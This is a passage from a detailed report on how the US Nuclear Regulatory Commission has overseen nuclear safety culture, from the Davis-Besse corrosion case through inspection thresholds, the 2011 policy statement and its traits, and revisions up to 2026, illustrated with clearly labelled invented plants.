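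Davis-Besse had received only Green ratings since the new oversight system began. Because the NRC thought well of FirstEnergy, it discussed and inspected the plant less than others. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and sent the people it had to plants with worse records.

### The inquiries

In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed an inadequate focus on nuclear safety, poor analysis of the safety implications of what staff saw, repairs that dealt with symptoms instead of causes, and a failure to apply lessons from other plants. Ibarra and Keefe summarize the company as concluding that its safety culture was inadequate and that it had emphasized production over safety.

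The NRC set up a Lessons Learned Task Force to examine the agency's own role, and the task force reported in September 2002. It found that the NRC, like FirstEnergy and the rest of the industry, had failed to follow up on experience at other plants. The agency had left information it already held out of its assessments of Davis-Besse, and it had enforced the ban on pressure boundary leaks inconsistently. Its inspections had not adequately examined whether staff felt free to raise concerns. The task force also found that FirstEnergy's answers to the NRC's 2001 request were inaccurate. It thought the NRC might have discovered the damage a few months earlier if the answers had been accurate.

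The task force described many failings that others would call cultural, including managers who did not ask questions and a long habit of accepting degraded equipment. But it did not use the term "safety culture", and none of its 51 recommendations called for a way to assess it.

GAO criticized that omission in May 2004. The NRC had tightened its inspection of how companies identify and fix problems, but GAO thought this would measure only the results of management's attitude to safety, and might reveal little until a company clearly broke the rules. It worried that the NRC would continue to rate companies as good shortly before discovering that their plants were dangerously degraded. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for assessing safety culture, using patterns in companies' performance as well as information about their organization. It noted that Canada, Finland, Sweden and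 the United Kingdom, among others, already assessed culture or reviewed companies' own assessments. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety had also urged it to resume work on a method. Possible indicators discussed at a committee meeting included how often a problem recurred and how long the company took to fix it.

The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation for the reasons already described. It argued that it had adequate means of judging how companies managed safety, and complained that GAO had ignored licensees' duty to give the NRC complete and accurate information.

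### Restart and penalties

FirstEnergy could not restart Davis-Besse without the NRC's approval. The company installed a new vessel head, replaced the plant's managers and revised the programmes that should have prevented the corrosion. The shutdown cost it about $640 million, more than half of which went on electricity to replace the plant's output.

The NRC panel overseeing the restart also asked FirstEnergy to assess its safety culture. NRC inspectors then checked whether the company had correctly identified what had gone wrong and whether its remedies were suitable and working. By December 2003 the inspectors saw significant improvement but were not sure it would last. In a company survey the previous month, about 17% of employees had indicated that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues.

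Safety culture was among the last issues the NRC resolved before it approved the restart in March 2004. It required FirstEnergy to have an independent assessment of it at the plant every year for five years. In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million. The fine was a record that still stood in 2017, but it was less than 1% of the cost of the shutdown. The Department of Justice was separately investigating whether FirstEnergy had given the NRC complete and accurate information.

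These demands are hard to reconcile with the letter the NRC sent GAO two months after the restart, in which it called evaluations of culture subjective and an intrusion into management. The agency objected to routine evaluations. Once a company had plainly failed, it was willing to have an assessor study the company's culture and to make culture a condition of operating, but an assessment made then could not give early warning of the failure.

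### Poor culture or unenforced rules

Some critics think the lesson of Davis-Besse is more about enforcement than culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/Safety by Intent #53* points out that only four of the task force's recommendations suggested considering stricter requirements, while most were about enforcing existing ones. The NRC already banned leaks through the pressure boundary. In 1999 it had also cited FirstEnergy for poor control of acid corrosion, after acid ate into the bolts on a valve. Inspectors approved the company's improvement plan but never checked that all of it had been carried out. At Millstone, too, workers had broken an explicit condition of the licence.

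Better enforcement would surely have helped, but it could not have been enough on its own. The leak was too small for inspectors to locate from the plant's measurements, and no rule required a company to find out why its air coolers had needed cleaning 28 times. The NRC depended on FirstEnergy to look for the leak, and the company's habits made it less likely to do so.

The best evidence that these habits mattered comes from the six other reactors by the same manufacturer. Their nozzles leaked too, but according to the NRC the leaks left only small amounts of dry crystals and did not corrode the heads. The agency attributed the damage at Davis-Besse to prolonged leakage combined with deposits the company had left on the head. The comparison is uncontrolled, since the other leaks may have been shorter and nobody had compared the companies' cultures. Still, it suggests that the decision to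 leave the deposits, under pressure of cost and schedule, helped make a common fault dangerous.

It is less clear that a culture assessment would have caught the problem in time. Lochbaum quotes the NRC as saying that workers at Millstone kept quiet because they feared retaliation, while workers at Davis-Besse raised problems but saw little done about them. A survey that asked only whether staff felt free to speak could therefore have missed what was wrong at Davis-Besse. An assessor who checked what happened to particular complaints would have had a better chance of finding it.

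The NRC's inspectors had seen most of the warning signs and took them to mean that a capable company was dealing with a nuisance. In effect, they had formed an opinion of FirstEnergy's management without any method for testing it, and that opinion influenced how closely the agency looked. The NRC's oversight still involved subjective judgement, even though the agency had declined to assess culture.

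The failure to enforce the rules may have had a cultural cause. NIRS blamed the decision to abandon the shutdown order on a management culture at the NRC that put FirstEnergy's finances first. The Inspector General's finding gives some support to this claim, but the missing records make it impossible to confirm.

One near-accident cannot show how often a culture assessment would give a useful warning, and researchers later studied that question using statistics from many plants. Davis-Besse did persuade the commissioners to revisit their 1998 position. In August 2004 they again refused to create a regulation or a routine inspection for safety culture, but they told staff to give more attention to the cross-cutting areas that inspectors already considered.

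## The NRC's inspection of safety culture, 2004 to 2014

On 1 July 2004, weeks after GAO had criticized the agency over Davis-Besse, NRC staff sent the commissioners SECY-04-0111, a paper setting out options for overseeing safety culture. In August the commissioners rejected option 3A, which was to develop an inspection process that would assess culture systematically and lead to further action by the agency. They approved option 3B, under which inspectors would give more attention to three cross-cutting areas they already considered: human performance, the identification and resolution of problems, and the safety-conscious work environment. By 2006 staff had turned this into a working system, which the NRC ran in much the same form until 2015.

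### What the commissioners turned down

By refusing option 3A, the commissioners gave up the chance to examine culture at plants with no visible problems. Davis-Besse had been such a plant, with only Green ratings until workers found the cavity. Under option 3B, inspectors would mostly consider culture after they had recorded a failing. The decision also spared the NRC from having to write a standard for good culture and defend it against companies that fell short. By contrast, Finland had a formal regulation and inspected management, staff development and safety culture every two years, J. Persensky of the NRC's research office told a public meeting in November 2005.

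The commissioners also told staff not to survey licensees' employees, and to rely on "inspector observations and other indicators already available to the NRC". They did not explain the ban, but they next asked for tools that would let inspectors use "more objective findings". Survey answers are opinions, and employees might slant them if they knew the regulator would act on the results.

The ban had a drawback, because a survey reaches people whose work has not yet produced a failing. The company's own survey at Davis-Besse in 2003, for example, had revealed doubts about management's priorities. NRC inspectors could still read company surveys, but each company would choose the questions and the timing, so the NRC could not easily compare plants.

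*Background and Status of Safety Culture Initiatives* (Schoenfeld and Jarriel, 2005), by two officials from the NRC's enforcement office, lists several other ideas that the commissioners had rejected. These included working with foreign regulators on objective indicators of culture and having the industry run an assessment process under NRC oversight. The commissioners also declined to have staff work out in advance how the NRC might intervene when a plant's culture was declining and the company had not responded. The lack of a plan became obvious at plants where inspectors spotted a decline and could not get the company to reverse it.

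The commissioners did add one requirement of their own, that staff decide whether each plant reaching Column 3 of the NRC's Action Matrix needed a specific evaluation of its safety culture. The NRC places each reactor in a column of the matrix according to its ratings, and gives more attention to reactors in columns further to the right. The commissioners were still uneasy about the term "safety culture", and suggested that "safety management" might be a better label for what inspectors would examine.

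### Settling on a method

Staff took more than a year to propose a detailed plan. Reyes (2005), the NRC's senior staff official, described two phases of work ending in January 2007 in *Status of Safety Culture Initiatives and Schedule for Near-Term Deliverables*. The work was based on a table of cultural attributes and the information inspectors could collect on each.

The commissioners approved the plan by three votes to two. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2005), Chairman Diaz thought parts of it would add "unpredictable and unnecessarily subjective elements" to the agency's oversight. Commissioner McGaffigan pointed out that the NRC had created the Reactor Oversight Process to replace a more subjective rating programme. Even Commissioner Merrifield, who voted in favour, complained that nobody had meant to start a project lasting several years. The commissioners' final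 instructions required, among other things, that ratings remain transparent, objective and predictable. These requirements are reasonable for a regulator, but they favour evidence that an inspector can count.

Meanwhile, staff held public meetings with power companies, their trade association and critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. A meeting in October 2005 produced ten possible approaches. Staff dropped five, including surveys by resident inspectors and a full inspection of culture during site visits, because they were inconsistent with what the commissioners had asked for. At a two-day meeting in late November, participants rejected options A to F. Staff eventually adopted an approach developed from option G.

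For the November meeting, staff had also checked how well the NRC's existing inspections covered 16 aspects of safety culture. The inspections covered resources, the handling of problems and the conduct of work extensively, but only indirectly covered decision-making, the prevention of retaliation and what the industry calls a questioning attitude, which means not taking conditions for granted. This last gap mattered because the task force on Davis-Besse had faulted managers there for failing to ask questions.

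The resulting scheme divided safety culture into 13 components. The NRC's *The Reactor Oversight Process' Safety Culture Approach Narrative* (2006) assigned nine to the three cross-cutting areas. Human performance, for example, included decision-making, resources, work control and work practices. Inspectors would consider the other four (accountability, continuous learning, the management of organizational change, and safety policies) only at plants whose ratings had slipped. Staff reasoned that routine inspections could not easily assess these four. They were probably right, but the four include much of what executives control. In an earlier draft, staff had grouped accountability with incentive schemes, so at a plant with good ratings the NRC would not normally examine whether bonuses rewarded output over safety.

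Staff described the finished system to the commissioners in a paper called SECY-06-0122. On 31 July 2006 they announced it to licensees in a notice, RIS 2006-13.

### From a failing to a cross-cutting issue

Between 2006 and 2015, the NRC went through the same steps each time an inspector noticed that something was wrong:

1. The inspector decided whether the licensee's performance had been deficient and whether the problem was more than minor. If it was, the inspector recorded a finding.
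2. The NRC gave the finding a colour, from Green to Red.
3. The inspector looked for the main cause. If it matched one of the NRC's cross-cutting aspects, which are narrower causes within the cross-cutting areas, the inspector tagged the finding with that aspect.
4. Twice a year, the NRC's regional office reviewed the findings of the past four quarters. Four or more with the same aspect made a cross-cutting theme.
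5. If the regional office also doubted that the licensee was dealing with the theme, it declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

At an invented plant called Harbour Point, a technician services a backup cooling pump in January and leaves a valve closed. A test the following week shows that the pump cannot deliver water. The resident inspector records a finding, which the NRC rates Green because a second pump was available throughout. The written procedure included a step to reopen the valve, which the technician signed off without doing. The inspector considers whether the procedure was badly laid out or the job rushed, decides that the main cause was a failure to follow the procedure, and tags the finding accordingly.

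By December the inspectors have recorded ten findings at Harbour Point, all Green, and tagged eight of them. Four of the eight, including the valve finding, have the same tag. In the other three, a worker missed a fire patrol, a crew skipped a radiation check, and contractors put up scaffolding beside safety equipment without the required review. None of these findings affects the plant's rating, which remains Column 1.

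The regional office now has a theme and asks what the company has done about it. If managers had noticed the pattern themselves, found that supervisors rarely watched jobs in progress, and changed that, the regional office could have taken no further action. But Harbour Point has only retrained the individuals involved, so the regional office declares an issue in its annual assessment letter.

The letter carries no fine, but the company has to enter the issue in its corrective action programme, analyse the causes and devise a remedy, which the NRC may review. If the issue is still open in the next letter, six months later, the regional office can ask for a written reply or a meeting. If it appears in a third letter in a row, the office can ask the company to assess its own safety culture. Staff made an exception for companies whose recurring issue was that they were bad at finding or evaluating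 problems, since they would also be bad at assessing themselves. By the third letter, nearly two years have passed since the technician left the valve closed, and Harbour Point may have had the best possible rating throughout.

Two of the steps depend on judgement. The first is deciding what caused each finding. If the inspector had attributed the scaffolding problem to a tight schedule, Harbour Point would have had only three matching findings, too few for a theme. The second is deciding whether the company's response was good enough, and the regional office had no formula for this.

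The threshold was also crude. A plant could have had three matching findings every year for a decade without ever reaching it. Plants where inspectors recorded more findings of every kind were more likely to reach it by chance. Power companies felt that the NRC often drew conclusions about culture from too little data, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US industry codifies nuclear safety culture*.

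McKenna's 2023 review for the NRC found that inspectors had tagged about 80% of Green findings each year from 2007 to 2021. McKenna took this stability as a sign that inspectors understood the system. But a steady rate does not show that two inspectors would have chosen the same tag for the same event, which matters more when four matching tags make a theme.

### What a tag could establish

The NRC warned against inferring too much from tags. In its manual for inspectors, which McKenna quotes, the agency says that tags or a cross-cutting issue "may be indicative of a potentially degraded safety culture". But it draws conclusions about culture only from assessments by qualified staff, either the licensee's or its own. An NRC official who said in 2010 that a plant had a cross-cutting issue in human performance was therefore not saying that the plant had a poor safety culture.

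This caution is reasonable because each tag recorded one inspector's view of the main cause of one failing. Most findings carried a tag, so it was normal for any plant to have some. Tags also covered only nine of the 13 components, and inspectors could assign one only after a failing had occurred. A company with a worrying attitude to cost could therefore have few tags if its equipment happened to be working well.

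The system would probably have missed the early signs at Davis-Besse, because only findings counted towards a theme. Inspectors had noted the clogged filters and rust particles in their reports as a nuisance, but had not issued a finding. The NRC's other changes after Davis-Besse had a better chance of catching such signs. Resident inspectors now had to look at every item entering a plant's corrective action programme and search for trends twice a year. They could also examine modifications that a company kept postponing, as FirstEnergy had postponed one to improve access to the reactor head. An inspector searching for trends might well have asked why the air coolers needed cleaning so often.

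Fear of retaliation was especially hard to detect through tags. The NRC set a lower threshold for it, so a single tagged finding could be enough to raise an issue, as could a letter from the NRC warning that events at a plant might discourage staff from speaking up. Yet by 2023 inspectors had used a tag of this kind only three times, the first at Peach Bottom in 2007. An inspector who finds a closed valve can usually trace it to a skipped step, but would seldom learn that another worker had noticed the valve and been afraid to mention it.

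The NRC relied instead on people who came forward. When someone alleged that workers at a plant were afraid to raise concerns, the agency could send a trained assessor under Inspection Procedure (IP) 93100. McKenna describes a case in which the NRC asked a company to look into its radiation protection department. The company found that staff were reluctant to speak, and it acted quickly. A follow-up inspection found that staff were no longer reluctant and that the department's performance had not suffered. At another plant, inspectors found that people were willing to raise concerns and stop work, but noticed weaknesses in leadership and in how respectfully people treated one another.

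The second case suggests that a trained assessor who interviews staff will learn about more than retaliation. But IP 93100 covered only the freedom to raise concerns, and inspectors needed the regional head's approval to use it. In 2023 the NRC still had no comparable procedure for following up other worries about culture at a plant in Column 1 or 2.

### More scrutiny as ratings fell

The NRC looked at culture more directly once a plant's ratings had slipped. It sorts plant safety into areas called cornerstones, such as events that could start an accident and the equipment that would limit the damage. A plant's column depended on how many poor results it had and whether they fell within the same cornerstone. The table gives the main routes into each column before 2015.

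| Column | How a plant got there | What the NRC did about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results Green | Tagged findings and looked for themes |
| 2 | One White result, or two in different cornerstones | Checked that the licensee's own analysis had considered culture (IP 95001) |
| 3 | Two White results in one cornerstone, or one Yellow | Decided whether to evaluate culture itself (IP 95002) |
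| 4 | Column 3 problems left unresolved, several Yellow results, or one Red | Reviewed an outside assessment and carried out its own (IP 95003) |

Column 5 is for plants whose performance the NRC considers unacceptable.

Suppose that the following spring another worker at Harbour Point leaves the same valve closed, and this time nobody notices for six weeks. The NRC rates the finding White and the plant moves to Column 2. The company has to analyse the root causes. Inspectors then check that it considered whether culture contributed, and that it dealt with any weakness it found. They can object to a careless analysis, but they do not assess the plant's culture themselves.

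A few months later an emergency generator fails because of a fault that staff had reported twice. This is a second White finding in the same cornerstone, so Harbour Point enters Column 3. In its analysis, the company blames a defective part from a supplier and does not examine why nobody acted on the reports.

Under IP 95002, inspectors had to decide for themselves whether any component of safety culture had caused the problem or contributed significantly to it. The NRC was supposed to do its own evaluation if the company had not considered a possible weakness that the inspectors thought could reasonably have been a major cause. Harbour Point meets both conditions, because the company did not examine its corrective action programme, which plainly failed. The NRC could also ask the company to commission an independent assessment.

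This arrangement carried out the commissioners' 2004 instruction, since staff made a decision about culture at every Column 3 plant. It also gave companies a reason to take safety culture seriously, because a thorough analysis could spare them an NRC evaluation. The drawback was that inspectors largely judged the company's written account of itself. If Harbour Point had discussed its corrective action programme intelligently and promised to improve it, the inspectors could have accepted that without doing their own evaluation.

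Something like this happened at two plants McKenna does not name. Both had substantive cross-cutting issues in 2008 and entered Column 3. Inspectors reviewed the companies' analyses, concluded that the companies had identified the right cultural weaknesses, and chose not to evaluate culture themselves. Both plants were in Column 3 again in 2010. By 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under a separate procedure for plants in a prolonged shutdown. The second plant was evidently Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the only one McKenna lists under that procedure.

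The same discretion worked well at two other plants, which entered Column 3 in 2010 and 2012 with no earlier signs of lasting cultural weakness. The NRC accepted their analyses too, and neither plant went beyond Column 2 in the ten years after returning to Column 1. Inspectors could have seen the difference at the time, because the two plants that relapsed already had open cross-cutting issues when their analyses were accepted. If an NRC rule had required an independent evaluation in such cases, assessors would have gone to both plants that relapsed.

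A third company had cross-cutting issues open from 2007 until 2011, when a Yellow result put its plant in Column 3. The NRC had raised its concerns throughout that time, but the company produced an analysis that satisfied the agency only after this serious failing. The analysis identified weak oversight of contract workers as one of the main problems, along with poor decision-making, work practices and corrective action.

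### The independent assessment in Column 4

Between 2006 and 2023 the NRC assessed safety culture in this way at only five plants: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. Each assessment was part of a much larger inspection of the plant's equipment, procedures and management. The purposes of that inspection include helping the agency decide whether a plant may keep operating (NRC, *Safety Culture Initiative Summary Results*, 2005).

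The company first had to obtain a third-party assessment of its culture. NRC inspectors evaluated that assessment and the company's root cause analysis, and the NRC then set the scope of its own assessment based on their findings. A thorough outside study should therefore have left the agency with less to do. The 2022 version of the procedure has separate stages for evaluating the outside study, planning the NRC's own assessment and carrying it out.

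The NRC trains safety culture assessors. To qualify, a candidate must understand the agency's legal authority and be able to gather information independently by reviewing material, observing people and talking openly with them. The NRC also expects assessors to combine what they learn into a conclusion the agency can support. Specialists from headquarters had already joined inspections at Davis-Besse and at the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey before the new system began. In 2005 Commissioner Lyons wanted only experienced headquarters staff to lead the assessments, so that the NRC would use the same method everywhere.

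The NRC bases its guidance for assessors on the idea that behaviour reflects values. Assessors examine how far a company's policies, programmes and processes ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve, which is essentially INSAG's test from 1991. The approach resembles an IAEA review, but the plant does not invite the assessors, and their conclusions can affect whether it keeps running.

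In the inspection report, the assessors describe which cultural weaknesses contributed to the plant's decline, whether the company had recognized them, and whether its planned remedies could work. At one of the five plants, the team's concerns led the company to look for a common cause behind weaknesses it had treated separately. The company concluded that its managers had paid too little explicit attention to safety culture, and had therefore been slow to recognize that the culture was declining. After each of these inspections, the NRC also reviews its own earlier oversight of the plant.

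McKenna reports that every assessment found several cultural weaknesses that had contributed to the decline. This is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds, because the assessors knew that the plant had failed and the NRC had sent them to help explain why. They were very unlikely to conclude that its culture was sound. The assessments are more convincing where they found specific weaknesses that the company had missed.

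One example is the plant McKenna calls "Licensee 2", which must be Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, because Pilgrim is the only one of the five in the NRC's north-eastern region. Two of its performance indicators for events that could start an accident turned White, which under the rules of the time put it in Column 3. The company did not deal with the underlying problems within four quarters, and in 2015 the NRC moved the plant to Column 4. The inspection team found several weaknesses in safety culture that the company had not identified while the plant was in Column 3. In later evaluations, which satisfied the team, the company traced the failure to notice and stop the decline to conditions at corporate level as well as at the plant. The NRC thought the proposed remedies could work if the company carried them out properly.

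Before any of this, inspectors' tags had shown signs of trouble at Pilgrim. The NRC's regional office had identified two cross-cutting themes there but decided that neither amounted to a substantive cross-cutting issue. The agency later reviewed its own conduct and found that the office had followed the rules and recorded its reasons. As at Davis-Besse, the NRC had noticed the signs and chosen not to press the company.

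At another of the five plants, the NRC did declare cross-cutting issues and kept them open for a long time. It used every option the system allowed, which meant letters, meetings and requests for an assessment. Its later review concluded that these efforts had been "ineffective in creating substantial and sustained improvement". In 2004 the commissioners had rejected the proposal to develop stronger responses to a company that let its culture decline, so the regional office had no further options until the plant's ratings fell.

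## The NRC's 2011 policy statement and its list of traits

In February 2008 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to extend the agency's safety culture policy to security, and to every organization with an NRC licence or certificate. The 2006 inspection system covered only power reactors. The 1989 policy statement was about running power plants, and the 1996 statement was about the freedom to raise concerns. After three years of drafting and public meetings, the NRC published its Final Safety Culture Policy Statement on 14 June 2011.

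The commissioners' interest in security went back to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the NRC ordered nuclear sites to strengthen their defences. It later found several violations of its security requirements that it blamed partly on poor culture. In the most visible case, security officers slept in a "ready room" during their shift at a power plant. The NRC also noted incidents in medicine, industry and fuel processing that weak culture had caused or made worse. Contributing factors included perceived production pressure and managers who did not properly oversee changes to a process.

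### Agreeing on the wording

In 2009 NRC staff adapted INSAG's definition and drafted a detailed list of characteristics, drawing partly on the 13 components that reactor inspectors already used. The final wording came mostly from a three-day public workshop in February 2010. The workshop's panel included medical and industrial users of radioactive material, power companies, members of the public, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that promotes safety at US plants.

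The panel defined nuclear safety culture as "the core values and behaviors" that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals", in order "to ensure protection of people and the environment". The Commission adopted this definition, which emphasizes the conflict between safety and other goals more than INSAG's does. The Commission kept INSAG's idea of proportion by asking for a culture that matches the significance of an organization's activities.

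The NRC had asked the public whether security needed a separate policy statement, and decided that one statement should cover both safety and security. Some commenters then warned that the word "security" in the definition and traits would confuse many licensees, especially those that use radioactive materials outside power plants. The Commission took the word out, but added that organizations should look for conflicts between safety and security and resolve them. For example, a locked door that keeps intruders out might also delay an operator who needs to reach equipment in an emergency.

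Commenters generally supported including suppliers of safety-related components in the policy, but some asked how the NRC could apply it to suppliers outside its jurisdiction. The Commission included them anyway, saying they need a good safety culture for the same reasons as everyone else. It could only encourage the Agreement States, which regulate certain nuclear materials in place of the NRC, to support the policy.

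The most consequential question was whether the policy should be a rule. One commenter called a policy statement "largely inadequate for purposes of establishing broad-reaching performance standards", and others asked how the NRC planned to enforce it. The Commission replied that it could still write a rule, but believed a statement was a more effective way to engage the people it regulates. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the agency had declared safety culture important without taking any steps to require it. He was right, but it would have been hard to write a rule that suited both hospitals and nuclear power stations and was precise enough to enforce.

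### The nine traits

The workshop panel agreed on eight traits of a good safety culture. NRC staff thought the list also needed to address complacency. An INPO study found strong support among plant personnel for a trait called "questioning attitude", and the staff added it, although public comments on it varied. The addition addressed one of the failings at Davis-Besse.

INPO's study also offered some support for the other traits. In a survey of safety culture, it identified groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, called factors, and these broadly matched the panel's list. This suggests that employees distinguish between the traits when they describe their workplaces, but it does not show that plants with the traits are safer.

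The examples in the table follow the NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language*, a later document also known as NUREG-2165.

| Trait | What it means | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do | A manager rewards someone who raised a safety problem |
| Problem identification and resolution | People report problems promptly, and the organization analyses and fixes them according to their importance | Workers record near misses as well as actual failures |
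| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety | A worker raises a concern at the briefing before a job |
| Work processes | The organization plans and controls work so that it stays safe | A crew checks that its instructions fit the job before starting |
| Continuous learning | People look for ways to make work safer | A plant changes a procedure after an event at another plant |
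| Environment for raising concerns | People can speak up without fear of retaliation | Staff can take a concern, in confidence, to someone outside their chain of management |
| Effective safety communication | People keep safety in view when they communicate | Executives explain what a budget decision means for safety |
| Respectful work environment | People trust and respect one another | A supervisor deals promptly with bullying |
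| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and keep checking whether something is wrong | Workers stop a job when equipment responds unexpectedly |

The Commission stated that the list was incomplete and had not been developed for inspections. It also said that the NRC may track an organization's performance, and may treat poor performance as a sign of possible trouble in its culture, but leaves the organization to monitor its own values.

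The NRC promotes the traits mainly through education. Its *Outreach and Education Materials* include case studies of real events and a four-page brochure on each trait, with scenarios. The IAEA used the traits as a basis for its 2020 harmonized model.

### A common language with industry

The nuclear industry had proposed a shared vocabulary before work on the statement began. Industry assessments used INPO's terms, while NRC inspectors used the 13 components, so a company might have to translate between the two. The NRC postponed work on the shared vocabulary until it had finished the statement, then held four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. Keefe, Frahm and colleagues (2014), all NRC staff, set out the results in NUREG-2165.

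The workshop panelists kept the nine traits and added a tenth, decision-making. They divided the ten traits into 40 attributes and gave examples of behaviour for each. INPO published the same vocabulary for its members in *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*. One addendum describes suitable behaviour at each level, from executives to individual workers, and another matches the new terms to the older ones used by INPO, the NRC and the IAEA.

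The trait "work processes", for example, has four attributes: work management, design margins, documentation and procedure adherence. The first example of procedure adherence is that individuals follow procedures. In the NRC's inspection manual, this attribute corresponds to H.8, a cross-cutting aspect in the area of human performance. Sieracki and Thompson's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety and Security* describes how inspectors applied H.8 to a licensee whose staff had not followed procedures for controlling security-related material. An inspector using the new vocabulary would also have applied H.8 at Harbour Point, the invented plant whose technician left a valve closed.

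A tag can also point to a more senior level of the organization. Sieracki and Thompson give the example of a licensee that did not properly test its intrusion detection system, because its test procedure left out one tactic an intruder might use. The tag was H.1, "resources", which corresponds to an attribute of leadership, making sure that staff have adequate procedures and equipment. The inspector had evidence of a bad test procedure, but the tag did not show whether the plant's leaders cared about security.

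The NRC adopted only parts of the common language for its reactor oversight, which uses 23 cross-cutting aspects, while the common language has 40 attributes. Some of the examples in NUREG-2165 would be easy to inspect, such as whether workers have labelled components clearly and accurately. Others describe states of mind, such as confidence that managers will resolve conflicts fairly, which an inspector would have to ask people about.

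The NRC uses the traits when it assesses culture directly, although they were not developed for inspections. In 2019 guidance, the NRC told the assessors it sends to Column 4 plants to look for evidence of all the traits in NUREG-2165. The agency picks interviewees at random, and at least two assessors separately collect information from each group of staff.

### What the NRC can enforce

The statement sets out what the Commission expects. It is not a regulation, and the NRC cannot enforce it against a licensee. NUREG-2165 has no legal force either.

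Protection from retaliation, however, has its own rule. Section 50.7 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.7) prohibits reactor licensees, applicants and their contractors from dismissing or otherwise discriminating against an employee for protected activities, such as reporting a possible violation to the NRC. The agency can fine a company that breaks this rule. But the rule is narrower than the trait called "environment for raising concerns", because staff may be afraid to speak up even at a plant where nobody has suffered retaliation.

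The NRC has two other tools for such cases. It can send a "chilling effect letter", which warns a company that events at its site may be discouraging staff from raising concerns. It can also issue a confirmatory order, usually after mediation, to make the company's promises of improvement legally binding. According to Sieracki and Thompson, it can use an order to address safety culture when the company has violated a regulation and the violation is in some way related to culture.

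Many other rules relate to the traits indirectly. For example, the agency can take enforcement action against a company that ignores a required procedure. Without such a violation, the agency has much less basis for acting.

Suppose vibration in a cooling pump at Cedar Bend, another invented plant, has been rising for three months but is still within its limit. An engineer mentions the latest reading at the morning meeting. The plant manager replies that the sensor is probably faulty and moves on to the schedule. The resident inspector has seen him dismiss two other odd readings the same way. Staff have recorded all three readings as the plant's procedures require, and the company has broken no rule.

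The inspector has good reason to think a questioning attitude is missing. NUREG-2165 includes almost exactly this case. It states that people should not automatically blame the instrument for an abnormal reading, and that senior managers should ask probing questions about anomalies. The inspector can ask the manager why he suspects the sensor and tell the regional office about the pattern. Inspectors routinely review the company's corrective action programme, so they can also check how the company evaluated the readings, which might uncover a failing.

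But the manager's lack of curiosity is not a finding in itself, so the inspector can't tag it and the regional office can't count it towards a cross-cutting theme. If Cedar Bend is in Column 1, the NRC has no inspection procedure for examining its leaders' attitudes. The NRC also can't rely on the policy statement to fine the company, demand an outside assessment or have the manager replaced.

If the engineer persists and the manager demotes her for it, the NRC can investigate under 10 CFR 50.7 and penalize the company, even if the pump turns out to be sound. It can also act if the pump fails and an inspection shows that the company neglected it. In both cases the NRC has to wait for something worse than the attitude the inspector noticed, as it did at Davis-Besse.

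### Industry's own monitoring

A company can act on signs of a weak safety culture even when they give the NRC no grounds for enforcement. In 2004, in response to Davis-Besse, INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, with content developed by an industry advisory group. In 2009 the power companies began a voluntary programme with INPO and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), to monitor and improve culture using those principles. The programme's guidance is NEI 09-07.

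Under NEI 09-07, a panel of managers at each site meets quarterly to review evidence about the plant's culture. Keefe and colleagues say executives and senior managers should use sources such as staff surveys, investigations of employees' concerns, independent assessments and comments from outside members of safety review boards for this kind of monitoring. Much of this evidence would never appear in an NRC finding. A panel at Cedar Bend could review the three dismissed readings immediately, without having to show that anyone had broken a rule.

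The obvious weakness is that managers are judging a culture they are largely responsible for. If Cedar Bend's plant manager chose the panel, its members might share his view of the sensor or hesitate to contradict him. Keefe and colleagues recommend that review boards include qualified, critical outsiders with varied backgrounds, which would help if the company listened to them. The NRC cannot compel a company to take part in a voluntary programme, so the programme's success depends on the attitudes it is supposed to monitor.

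### The statement after the 2025 and 2026 revisions

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to carry out a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance. The NRC still presented the policy statement as current on its website in May 2026, and Keefe and colleagues' document was still available there in July.

The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, updated in March 2026, lists no rulemaking named after safety culture or employee protection, but several of the listed proposals would amend Part 50, which contains the retaliation rule. One of them, on radiation protection, is not due to become final until February 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The policy statement is not a regulation, so the Commission could withdraw it without a rulemaking.

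The connection between the traits and routine inspection has weakened. On 14 May 2026 the NRC (2026) changed its procedures so that inspectors link a finding only to one of the three broad cross-cutting areas, and no longer to a specific aspect. The two findings that Sieracki and Thompson describe, one about staff not following procedures and the other about an inadequate test, would now both come under "human performance". The same revision gave inspectors at Column 2 plants guidance on using IP 93100, the procedure for following up fears about raising concerns, when they identify a safety culture problem.

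## Industry objections and the narrowing of NRC oversight, 2014 to 2026

In 2015 the NRC raised its thresholds for turning inspectors' findings into a formal concern about a plant's safety culture. By 2025 Congress and President Trump wanted leaner inspection, the nuclear industry had sent the agency dozens of suggestions, and the NRC's own inspectors had doubts about the system. In May 2026 the agency replaced its 23 cross-cutting aspects with three broad areas.

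### The 2015 thresholds

In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings with the same cross-cutting aspect to six. It also added a threshold for each area as a whole: 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, would make a theme even if their aspects differed. Either way, the same theme now had to appear in three consecutive assessments, rather than one, before the NRC opened a cross-cutting issue.

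The NRC assesses plants twice a year, covering the previous twelve months each time, so three assessments in a row cover two years. Suppose workers at a plant start skipping steps in procedures in January, and inspectors record six findings with that tag by December and continue at the same rate. The NRC cites the theme in its letters early in the second year, that summer, and early in the third year, when it opens the issue, just over two years after the first finding. Under the old rules, it could have acted a year earlier. If the first six findings all came in December, the wait would be little more than a year. But the NRC might never open an issue at a plant with five matching findings every year.

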